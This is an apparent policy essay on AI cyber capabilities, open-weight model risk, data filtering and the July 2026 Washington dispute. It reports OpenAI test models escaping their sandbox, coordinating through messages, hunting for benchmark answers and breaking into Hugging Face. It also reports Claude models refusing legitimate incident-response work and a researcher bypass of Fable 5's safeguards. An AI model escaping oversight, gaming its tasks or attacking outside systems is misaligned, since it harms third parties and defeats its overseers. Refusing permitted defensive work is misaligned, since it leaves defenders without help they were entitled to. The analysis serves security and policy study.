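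The test was easier than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected servers from the start, although Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, noted that they still had no login credentials. The models also ran without their usual safeguards, one important Windows protection was off, and no security team was watching. The absence of a security team may matter most. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model succeeded in every simulated network attack but in only 52 per cent of tests of avoiding detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and it did not defeat fully hardened targets. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI nevertheless called its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models' new behaviour suggested abilities the test had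 not captured.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. If an open-weight model followed four to seven months later, it would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027. But GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, could also solve the Zero Energy network. Counting from that release, an open-weight model might solve it between January and April. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, used a lag of four to six months and said more cautiously that comparable abilities would probably appear in open models during 2027.

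AISI warned against this kind of calculation in its July study. It got its four-month result by matching GLM-5.2 with models released in February, before the large jumps of April, and wrote that it did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. Later evidence supports the warning. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. In October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index was still GLM-5.3, which was released in August and was level with closed models from about January or February.

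Open-weight developers have taken much longer to match a jump in capability before. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that 11 months later no open-weight model had caught up with it on one set of unusual programming tasks, even though DeepSeek had published a capable reasoning model after four months. An 11-month delay after GPT-6 Astra's release would last until August 2027. Organisations that prepare for January will lose little if the model comes in August, but those that wait for a firmer date may still be replacing old systems when someone publishes the weights.

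## The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Unlike the simulated networks in the government tests, Hugging Face had people defending it. When its investigators tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, Claude refused much of the work, so the investigators used GLM-5.2 instead. Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

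### From a test to a real company

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and kept the models off the internet. Most of the later activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model. The models began leaving each other messages in shared software, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. They then started searching for the answers to the tasks.

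OpenAI missed some early signs. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity from an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 5 July OpenAI discovered that an internal service had been taken over, and it traced the takeover to the models. It shut the service down, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. A day later the models were reaching the public internet again. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold ExploitGym's solutions, and between 11 and 13 July they used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter its production systems.

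According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from 9 to 13 July. Most of these actions failed. The models reached internal systems and copied four private code repositories, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to cybersecurity tests.

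Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its test systems, and a day later it found evidence linking its models to the attack. OpenAI (2026) made this public on 21 July.

### The refusals

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort through alerts, had caught the intrusion, but investigators still had to work out which systems the attacker had entered and which credentials it had taken. They wanted a model to read the log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company did not name the providers at first,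 but its second report identified Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work", according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026).

The investigators then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the sequence of events, list the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Speed mattered because an attacker can keep using stolen credentials until the owner replaces them. Running the model locally also meant that the investigators didn't have to send those credentials outside the company.

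*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published nine days before the first recorded action, explains why such refusals happen. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request, and Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A log of attack commands looks the same whether an investigator or a criminal submits it, so a classifier without information about the sender will block some investigators' requests or allow some criminals'.

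### The argument for models that no supplier can restrict

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a company under attack needs tools that won't refuse to look at malicious code or get its account flagged. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Attackers ignore usage policies, so in his view safeguards mainly hold back defenders, and publishing models is the fastest way to equip all defenders. His claim that attackers already use AI agents has some support from the security company Sysdig, which had reported earlier that month that an agent carried out a ransomware attack entirely by itself.

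In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) applied the argument to proposals to ban Chinese models. He wrote that a US ban would have stopped an American company from defending its own network. He accepted that Chinese models could contain hidden back doors, but wanted policymakers to also consider what would be lost by banning them. The question was already being debated in Washington, where an industry letter appeared within days.

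David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, concluded instead that American developers should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models perform. That would have helped Hugging Face without anyone publishing more weights, but it would also help attackers who use American models. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

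The incident also showed that closed models can be dangerous. Before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face had guessed that the attacker was using either an open-weight model or a hosted one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed. In fact, OpenAI was running the models itself, with full control over them, and took eleven days to notice that they had got out. Keeping the weights secret stopped outsiders from misusing the research model but did not protect them from it. Schneier remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis.

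The intrusion is a good reason to regulate what closed developers do inside their own laboratories, but it gives little support for publishing equally capable models. OpenAI found afterwards that the software and instructions it uses in ChatGPT could make the models more than a hundred times less likely to attack outside systems during the test. Anyone running downloaded weights can leave such protections out. OpenAI had also shut the research model down by 25 July. If the weights had been public, other people could have kept running it.

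### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the intrusion, Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. The two are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards so that its users can do defensive security work. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

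The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, and that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users. When Anthropic tested weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws and could write the same code. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld an ability that people could easily get from other models.

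Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in a post reported by Fortune. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Hugging Face's investigators had their requests refused about two weeks later. The new classifier may have contributed to the refusals, but the older safeguards might also have blocked a log full of attack commands, and Opus refused too.

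For customers worried about depending on a supplier, the suspension is more troubling than the refusals, because they had done nothing to cause it and got no warning. A company running a downloaded model could have kept using it. However, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its customers lost only the best one. The power to withdraw a model would also have been valuable if the bypass had been as serious as the government feared.

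### Vetted access for defenders

A developer can also reduce refusals by verifying its users and relaxing safeguards for legitimate security teams. OpenAI began doing this in February 2026 through the programme described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By April it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offered approved organisations reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, though not on its strongest models. If approved, Hugging Face might have been able to analyse its log with Opus. Vetted access could therefore have solved the immediate problem without giving criminals the same help.

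Organisations need the approval before an emergency, but many won't think of applying until someone attacks them. Hugging Face advises companies to choose a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines, which also takes preparation. Hugging Face had the computers and expertise to do this, but a small hospital probably doesn't. The hospital could rent a model from a third-party host, but would then have to trust another company with its logs.

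Vetted access also lets the supplier decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Approval did not protect organisations from the government's order in June, which covered Mythos 5, a model only approved organisations could use. An investigator who uses a hosted model may also have to send it live credentials. At that time Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass the safeguards.

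Vetting can deal with most refusals, but the customer still depends on the supplier and its government. A well-prepared security team could use an approved closed model for the hardest work and keep an open-weight one in reserve. The team would not need a new open-weight release every time the best closed model improved, as long as the reserve model could still do the job.

### What providers changed

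OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack and encouraged other defenders to apply. On 10 August it extended a scheme that lets approved security companies use its cyber models on their customers' behalf, including for incident response. Only the security company uses the models directly, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). A hospital under attack could hire an approved company instead of applying for its own access. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support for defenders of essential services (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026).

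On 21 August, Anthropic said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that approved teams would get fewer refusals from Opus and Sonnet and, later, access to Mythos-class models. It opened the enlarged programme on 6 October with three levels of access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also relaxed the safeguards for everyone else. Fable 5.1, released in September, is allowed to look for software flaws, which Fable 5 was not. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, should see the cyber safeguards intervene about 60 per cent less often per session. That figure is an average over programming sessions, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards would interrupt an investigator who submitted thousands of real attack commands. Requests to write exploits or test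 a network by attacking it still go to an Opus model.

Many of these changes would probably have happened without the intrusion. Anthropic had said in June that it intended to expand its verification programme, and its August announcement did not mention Hugging Face. Developers had also been complaining about Fable's safeguards. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. The only change that clearly resulted from the attack was OpenAI admitting Hugging Face to its programme.

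### How far one incident can settle the question

In this case, an open-weight model helped one defender when closed models would not. A single case can't establish whether open release helps defenders more than attackers overall. That would require estimating how many attacks open-weight models make possible and how many they prevent or shorten. The evidence is also skewed toward defensive uses, because a company that defends itself with GLM-5.2 may publish a report about it, while a criminal who uses GLM-5.2 has good reason to hide it.

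GLM-5.2 was also months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, but it could still reconstruct an attack by stronger models, because reading a record of an attack is easier than inventing the attack. For this kind of work, defenders need a competent model that they control, not necessarily one at the frontier. The case therefore supports keeping models like GLM-5.2 available much more than it supports publishing an AGI-level one. Prevention may be different, because the OpenAI models got in partly through previously unknown flaws, and finding those flaws first might require a model about as capable as the attacker's.

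Hugging Face has a commercial interest in the argument because it built its business around open models, and Delangue had opposed restrictions on them before. His broader conclusions therefore call for caution, but the basic facts don't depend on his account. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies made contact, and Anthropic acknowledges that it blocks some harmless security requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because vetted access keeps defenders as their customers.

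## Training models without dangerous knowledge so that they can be published

Hugging Face's investigators could rely on GLM-5.2 because no supplier could stop them from using it, but this also means that no supplier can stop a criminal. Refusals offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because fine-tuning removes the refusals and leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. Some researchers therefore want developers to publish models that never learned the most dangerous subjects. If this worked, developers could keep publishing very capable models, and most users would lose only knowledge they never needed.

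### Filtering biology out of the training data

Researchers at EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford ran one of the largest public tests of this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

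Examining hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing, so the researchers built a two-stage filter. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on relevant biology. About 92 per cent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and went straight through. A small classifier trained on examples labelled by experts could then judge the rest. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

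The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list flagged, which was 8.4 per cent of the total in the main phase of training. Much of that text was harmless. In the final phase, where the researchers tried both versions, the classifier cleared nearly half of what the list had flagged.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. To measure dangerous knowledge, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about facts that are fairly harmless but close to what someone making a biological weapon would need. Always picking the longest answer would have scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance in a harder format that prevented them from comparing the options.

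The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, over ten times as many as the best protections added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid one of those protections but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

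This attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, or about $100 at $3 an hour per chip, so anyone who could run it could afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues thought that suitable training text would be harder to get. The documents and test questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. But an attacker might get some of it from another, unfiltered open-weight model, so the protection depends partly on what other developers have published.

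Filtering also did not stop the models from using information given to them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Another method, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that its internal processing fails on dangerous subjects. It largely prevented the models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

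### Does the protection grow with the model?

The *Deep Ignorance* models were far smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026, some of which have more than a trillion parameters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small have little dangerous knowledge to remove, so the researchers used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, which preserved more of the harmless text.

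The largest model filtered in this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Removing whole documents instead had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computation. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

That trend describes how far behind a filtered model starts, but an attacker cares how much text it needs to catch up. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this in *DETER*, also using medicine. As model size increased from 113 million to about a billion parameters, the medical text needed to undo filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens to 100,000, about the length of a short novel.

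Glarou and Jaggi got much better results by also training the model in reverse on some of the removed documents. At regular intervals, they adjusted the weights to make the correct next word in a medical document less likely. An attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens to undo the protection in the largest model, about 20 times as many, and this advantage grew with the model's size. However, that much medical text, about the length of 20 short novels, is still very easy to find.

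These figures look far worse than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful once the model could predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model could. A model can make some of that improvement by learning the vocabulary and style of such articles. *Deep Ignorance* tested models on specific facts, which probably take more text to learn and matter more to an attacker. Neither study tested whether a retrained model could help someone carry out a real task.

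### Modules that a developer can delete before release

Filtering removes knowledge from every copy of a model, including one that a vaccine laboratory might want to use. A developer that wanted versions with and without virology would have to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get both from one training run. The software company AE Studio did the research with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

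Their method, called GRAM, gives the model a module for each sensitive subject, made of a small group of artificial neurons added to every layer. When the model trains on a virology paper, it uses both its general weights and its virology module to predict each word. The training software always adjusts the module but adjusts the general weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so knowledge of virology builds up mostly in the module.

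The developer would delete the virology module before publishing the model, so nobody who downloaded the model could switch the module back on. The developer could keep the complete version for vetted laboratories and charge for it without competition from third-party hosts, which might give some companies a commercial reason to publish the rest of the model.

In the main experiment, models with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. A developer could keep or delete each module, which gives 16 versions. The researchers measured how well a version predicted unseen text on each subject, and compared it with an ordinary model at different points in its training. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data, with almost no loss of general performance.

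GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers left half of the training data unlabelled, as a developer with an imperfect classifier might. On the removed subjects, the GRAM model performed only as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training, while the filtered model matched one 85 per cent of the way through. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an earlier version of the idea and suggests a reason. Once some parameters had specialised in biology, unlabelled text about biology changed mainly those parameters.

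Roland and colleagues used a much weaker test of resistance to attack than *Deep Ignorance* did. They fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens per subject, roughly a 600th as much text. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, but the researchers expected an attacker with more data or computing power to recover some of the knowledge. Judd Rosenblatt, who runs AE Studio, has nonetheless made GRAM the centrepiece of a proposed national strategy, which takes more confidence than the experiments yet support. According to AE Studio's newsletter, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the United States should build the world's most capable open-weight model and remove its dangerous abilities before release.

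In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module set larger models further back than smaller ones, relative to ordinary models of the same size. But the larger models were still better at the deleted subjects than the smaller ones, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. Security depends on this absolute ability rather than the relative loss, because it determines how much the model can help an attacker.

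Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never do so. The researchers also have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. The further training this requires might weaken the separation between the modules and the rest of the model.

### What researchers have yet to test

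*Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), rates filtering training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, along with audits by people who have full access to the weights. AISI helped run *Deep Ignorance*, so it was partly judging its own work. But its researchers have also been open about the gaps, and several contributed to the list of 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

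Filtering has worked for broad areas of science, but less well for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as producing abusive text. Its success also seems to depend on details of the method. Casper and colleagues note that filtering appeared ineffective in gpt-oss, which OpenAI examined in its worst-case study. Developers disclose so little about what they filter that outsiders can't tell why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

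Researchers have mostly tested these protections against fine-tuning, but an attacker could also merge the model with another one, delete selected weights or train it on another model's answers. Casper and colleagues also question whether any protection of this kind can be strong enough to matter, since thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Another open problem on AISI's list is teaching models false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by having a Claude model rewrite their biology documents to include errors. Training on the false versions gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. The researchers suspected that even false biology had made the models better at guessing the answers.

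### Looking up or working out what is missing

A model could lack detailed knowledge of virology and still match skilled people across most other intellectual work, so filtering the training data doesn't by itself prevent a model from reaching AGI-level capability. But a model that capable might be able to recover the knowledge its developer removed.

A model trained without dangerous knowledge could still look it up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper can read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the model only repeats the paper, but an AGI-level model might read hundreds of papers, combine them and explain the result to a novice, which is much of what an expert would do. The gap in its training might still slow it down, since people search more effectively on subjects they know. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether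 this is true of large models.

A model might also infer the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models identified a concept from training examples that each gave only part of the information. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on facts about fictional chatbots and then used those facts to work out which chatbot had produced certain examples. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. These tasks are far simpler than reconstructing a laboratory method, and some laboratory skill comes only from trial and error. But if the ability grows as models improve, filtering will be least effective for the most capable models.

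Rathi and Radford acknowledge that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from a few documents that slipped through the filter, or from a few examples found with a search tool. They still expect filtering to help, because a model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length, giving monitoring software more chances to detect it. Roland and colleagues gave a similar answer when a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful for models that can work out missing knowledge.

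That answer is convincing only for a closed model, whose developer can monitor its reasoning. For open-weight models, the remaining benefit is that an attacker needs extra time and computing to rebuild the knowledge, and both will probably shrink as models improve. A developer could make rebuilding harder by removing more, perhaps most of molecular biology, but the model would then be much less useful for medicine.

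### Cyber skills and ordinary programming

Cyber skills are harder to remove than knowledge of virology. A developer can leave virology papers out of the training data without much effect on a model's ability to write software. But finding a security flaw means understanding what a program does and where it goes wrong, which is also how a programmer fixes ordinary bugs. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to break into computers came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic did not specifically train it to do this, so a filter aimed at hacking manuals would probably have left most of the ability intact.

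GRAM's cybersecurity results do little to address this concern. The cybersecurity module learned from research papers, and after deleting it, the researchers tested how well the model predicted the text of such papers. They did not test whether the model could still find or exploit a flaw in a program. Anthropic and Roland et al. both acknowledge that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

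*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tests a method that marks hazardous text during training instead of removing it, found a similar difference between biology and cybersecurity. For biology, general encyclopedia articles were enough to preserve the model's harmless knowledge. For cybersecurity, the researchers added about 4,000 documents from the field, because harmless security knowledge is so close to the hazardous kind that the model would otherwise tend to refuse harmless questions.

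Information is also easier to look up in cybersecurity. A model with no special knowledge of hacking could read the published security fixes that GLM-5.3 used to attack Firefox, and if it could program well enough, it might work out which flaws they repaired.

Successfully removing a model's cyber skills would also make it less useful to defenders. GLM-5.2 might have been little help to Hugging Face if it had lacked knowledge of cybersecurity. A developer could offer the complete model to vetted security teams, but those teams would again need a supplier's permission to use it.

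## The July 2026 dispute in Washington over Chinese open weights

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model helps only if the developer does it, and American officials can't make a Chinese company do so. In July 2026 some officials considered restricting Chinese models instead. Moonshot had begun offering Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top of general benchmarks and cost much less than comparable American models, though government testers found it much less capable than those models at cyberattacks. Within two weeks, most large American AI companies had taken a public position on open weights.

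### Proposals the administration had already rejected

Most of the measures had been considered before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered an advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models. The White House also considered an executive order that would have let companies host such models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about holding back innovation blocked all of these plans. By the time K3 appeared, some of those officials had left, and colleagues more concerned about national security had gained influence.

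Three senior officials debated for weeks what to do: Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The options included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* also lists a declaration of national emergency that would restrict transactions involving Chinese models. At one point the White House favoured bans on particular models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

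After technology companies objected, the administration shelved these plans and focused on making American models more competitive. In public, it supported open release but condemned what it called theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended ordinary distillation but accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable model, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*. Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for companies that did such copying on an industrial scale.

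In August the administration completed, but does not plan to publish, a framework for testing advanced models. Companies may choose to submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models already released. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models".

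The framework therefore does the least about open-weight models, which most need testing before release because their developers can't correct or withdraw them afterwards. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* made a similar objection. It called a ban a terrible idea but said this didn't justify exempting the models from measures to reduce risk.

### The industry letter

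Microsoft organised the main letter against restrictions, dated 24 July. By 2 August, 235 companies had signed it, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Start-ups had made a similar appeal two days before, in which the investment firm Y Combinator and 178 other signatories wrote that denying American start-ups access to models available abroad would raise their costs while foreign competitors kept using the models.

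Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with economic claims. Start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without training one. Competition among developers, hosts and chip makers lowers prices. Customers can keep their data under their own control and avoid depending on a single supplier.

Good evidence supports these claims. Twenty-six hosts were competing to sell GLM-5.3 Flash within three weeks of its release, and a government order had cut off Fable 5's customers for 19 days in June. At a summit that month, President Macron of France warned that American AI companies would suffer too if Washington could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But the signatories also recommend saving frontier models for the hardest problems and using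 cheaper ones for everything else. Most of the economic benefits they describe therefore come from models good enough for ordinary work, and would remain under a rule that covered only the most dangerous models.

The signatories then concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need comparably capable models to find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 that month is an example, but vetted access to closed models can also meet much of this need.

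The signatories also claim that openness may make AI safer. They say closed models can be stolen or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". This argument is hard to dismiss because OpenAI had disclosed three days earlier that its closed models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories add that many outside researchers can find weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software.

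The comparison with software is weaker. The owners of an open-source web server install fixes to protect themselves, but attackers, like the offenders who kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5, have no reason to switch to a safer model.

The signatories ask the government to expand access to computing, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for products that a regulator can recall, but not for published weights, which cannot be recalled. The signatories do not say whether any ability would make a model too dangerous to publish.

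### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign the letter. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He agreed with the letter on access and customer control, and partly on competition.

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He argued that publishing the weights makes no difference to this threat, and that the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open-weight models may add to that risk, but banning American businesses from using them would not help, because the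 attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

He proposed three measures instead. The United States should stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling. It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to undergo safety testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He thought the testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

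Amodei did not say what should happen to an open-weight model that fails mandatory testing. If the developer could publish it anyway, the test would only warn people. If the government could block publication, the testing requirement would amount to a ban on releasing particular models' weights, much as SB 1047 would have. Someone could support that and still oppose banning open weights as a category, but it is a much larger restriction than "no ban" suggests.

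Just Security also proposes testing, as a condition of selling any model in the United States. China already requires developers to submit models for approval before offering them to the Chinese public, though it checks them mainly for political content. Market access would give Moonshot a commercial reason to cooperate. However, criminals can use a model that isn't legally on sale, so this requirement has the same weakness Amodei sees in a ban.

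### Whether wide access helps defenders more

The two sides disagree less than they appear to in public. The signatories accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern, and Amodei accepts most of their economic case. Their main disagreement is factual. The signatories expect that giving many people access to powerful models will help defenders more than attackers, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers will gain more, particularly in biology.

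His reason is that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. Suppose a model cuts the time a group needs to make a pandemic virus from 24 months to two, and the time needed to design a vaccine from two months to two days. Vaccine design has speeded up more, but if testing, manufacturing and vaccination still take 12 months, defenders need just over 12 months instead of 14, and the attackers are ready far sooner.

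Defence is easier in cybersecurity. A company can search its own software for flaws before an attacker does, and one patch can protect every machine that installs it. Almost all of the letter's examples come from cybersecurity. But many hospitals and small companies install patches slowly, so a model that finds flaws quickly may still help attackers more than defenders for months after its release. The letter could therefore be right about promptly updated software but wrong about biology.

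Amodei says rigorous testing before release should answer such questions. Evaluators can test how much a model helps someone find a flaw or plan an experiment, but not how quickly hospitals will update their computers or factories will produce a vaccine. Deciding whether to publish a model also requires evidence about those delays, which neither the letter nor Amodei's reply provides.

### The distillation accusations

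Five months before K3 appeared, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of the model's release.

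The accusation about K3 was more specific and less convincing. Kratsios said Moonshot had distilled Fable, which Moonshot denied. Because of the June suspension, customers could use Fable 5 for only about 18 of the 37 days between its release and K3's debut. For this reason, Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, judged that Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher." Moonshot could still have used earlier Claude models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the time that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's.

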